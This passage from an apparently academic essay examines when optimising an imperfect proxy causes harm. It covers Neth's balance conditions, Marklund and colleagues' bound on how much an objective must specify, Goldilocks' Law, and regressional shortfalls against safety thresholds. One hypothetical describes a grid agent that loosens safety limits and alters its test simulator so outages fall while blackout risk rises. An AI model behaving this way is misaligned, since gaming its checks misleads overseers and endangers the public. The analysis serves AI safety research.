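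The ideal loss is positive if the best possible world has more than the minimum of at least one thing the proxy omits, a condition Neth calls *Minimal Balance*. This condition seems very plausible, but it implies only that people miss the best outcome. For an actual loss, Neth relies on a stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, under which running out of some omitted thing would be worse than the status quo, however much the proxy rose.

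Even Actual Balance doesn't imply disaster. A department that floods journals with near-identical papers is worse off than before, but it can recover. Neth's results also describe only where optimisation ends, not how far an optimiser has to go before the harm starts or whether anyone would notice in time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a way to keep optimisation beneficial. Small steps improve the world if the proxy covers the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and the optimiser wastes nothing. People then have to update the proxy as their priorities change. Neth objects that this requires people to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, but they use proxies because such things are hard to measure. His objection seems right for the exact method, but a rough version, in which people revise a proxy when they notice what it leaves out,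 requires much less knowledge.

### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend the further premise differently. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and that people can usually fix an objective once they see what is wrong with it. They are concerned about a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes.

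In this model, an outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what an agent could achieve knowing nothing about the world or people's wishes. The danger therefore comes from competence rather than incompetence. A humanoid robot running a random, untrained program would probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

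Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's wishes that the objective must contain if the average result is to reach the safety threshold:

bits needed ≥ D(s, b)/a

Here s is the safety threshold, and b is slightly above the average value that a capable agent would produce by pursuing the best objective that contains no information about people's wishes. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The quantity a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by a makes the bound much larger because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the objective has to identify enough of them for at least one to be within reach.

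If s is 0.5, b is 0.001 and a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. Providing them through yes-or-no judgements would take at least 4 million judgements, which is a lot but feasible for a large company. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

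The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. An agent that learned that one blackout is bad would then learn nothing about a slightly different blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share one value, but the groups are still independent of each other. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because it makes an unfamiliar outcome with a high score no more likely to be good than any other unfamiliar outcome, whereas we can normally infer something about new cases from people's judgements about familiar ones.

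The electricity grid example is more persuasive than the bound. An agent has to reduce outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. This meets the further premise, because the same change improves the proxy and worsens the target. A designer could forbid this trick, but would have to think of the others too.

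Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Even with very little information about people's wishes, there is some objective that improves on the uninformed starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The proof requires that the best uninformed strategies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe in practice.

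The further premise is therefore plausible when a fixed proxy leaves out something important, raising the proxy uses up or endangers that thing, and the optimiser is capable enough to push the proxy very far before anyone stops it. An imperfect proxy does not necessarily meet these conditions. The fall in gold scores when reward models are optimised is evidence that optimisation can make results worse, but the experiments measured a decline in the quality of answers, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

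### When a shortfall is harmful

Garrabrant calls regressional failure by far the most benign of his four types. This is less reassuring when people use the score to decide both which option to choose and whether to go ahead at all.

Suppose the best of many proposed projects has a score of 2.5 and costs 2.2. If the score were accurate, the project would bring a gain of 0.3. But if the correlation between score and true value is 0.8, the project's expected value is only 2.0, so the expected result is a loss of 0.2. If the organisers could learn the true value after starting and get all their money back, they would keep the project only if it was worth more than it cost, and their expected gain would be about 0.15. The relationship between score and value is the same in both cases, but the overestimate leads to an expected loss only when the choice is irreversible.

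A shortfall can even be disastrous if the target has to reach some minimum. Suppose a system is safe only if its true quality is at least 3, and its developers release it with a score of 4. The score is 1 above the minimum, but the expected quality is 3.2 and there is a 37 percent chance that the system is unsafe. To be 99 percent sure that it is safe, they would need a score of about 5.5.

If the relationship is constant, the developers should keep improving the score, because each increase makes the system safer. If the relationship reverses above 4, requiring a score of 5.5 would make the system more dangerous, and the developers would see only that the score had gone up.
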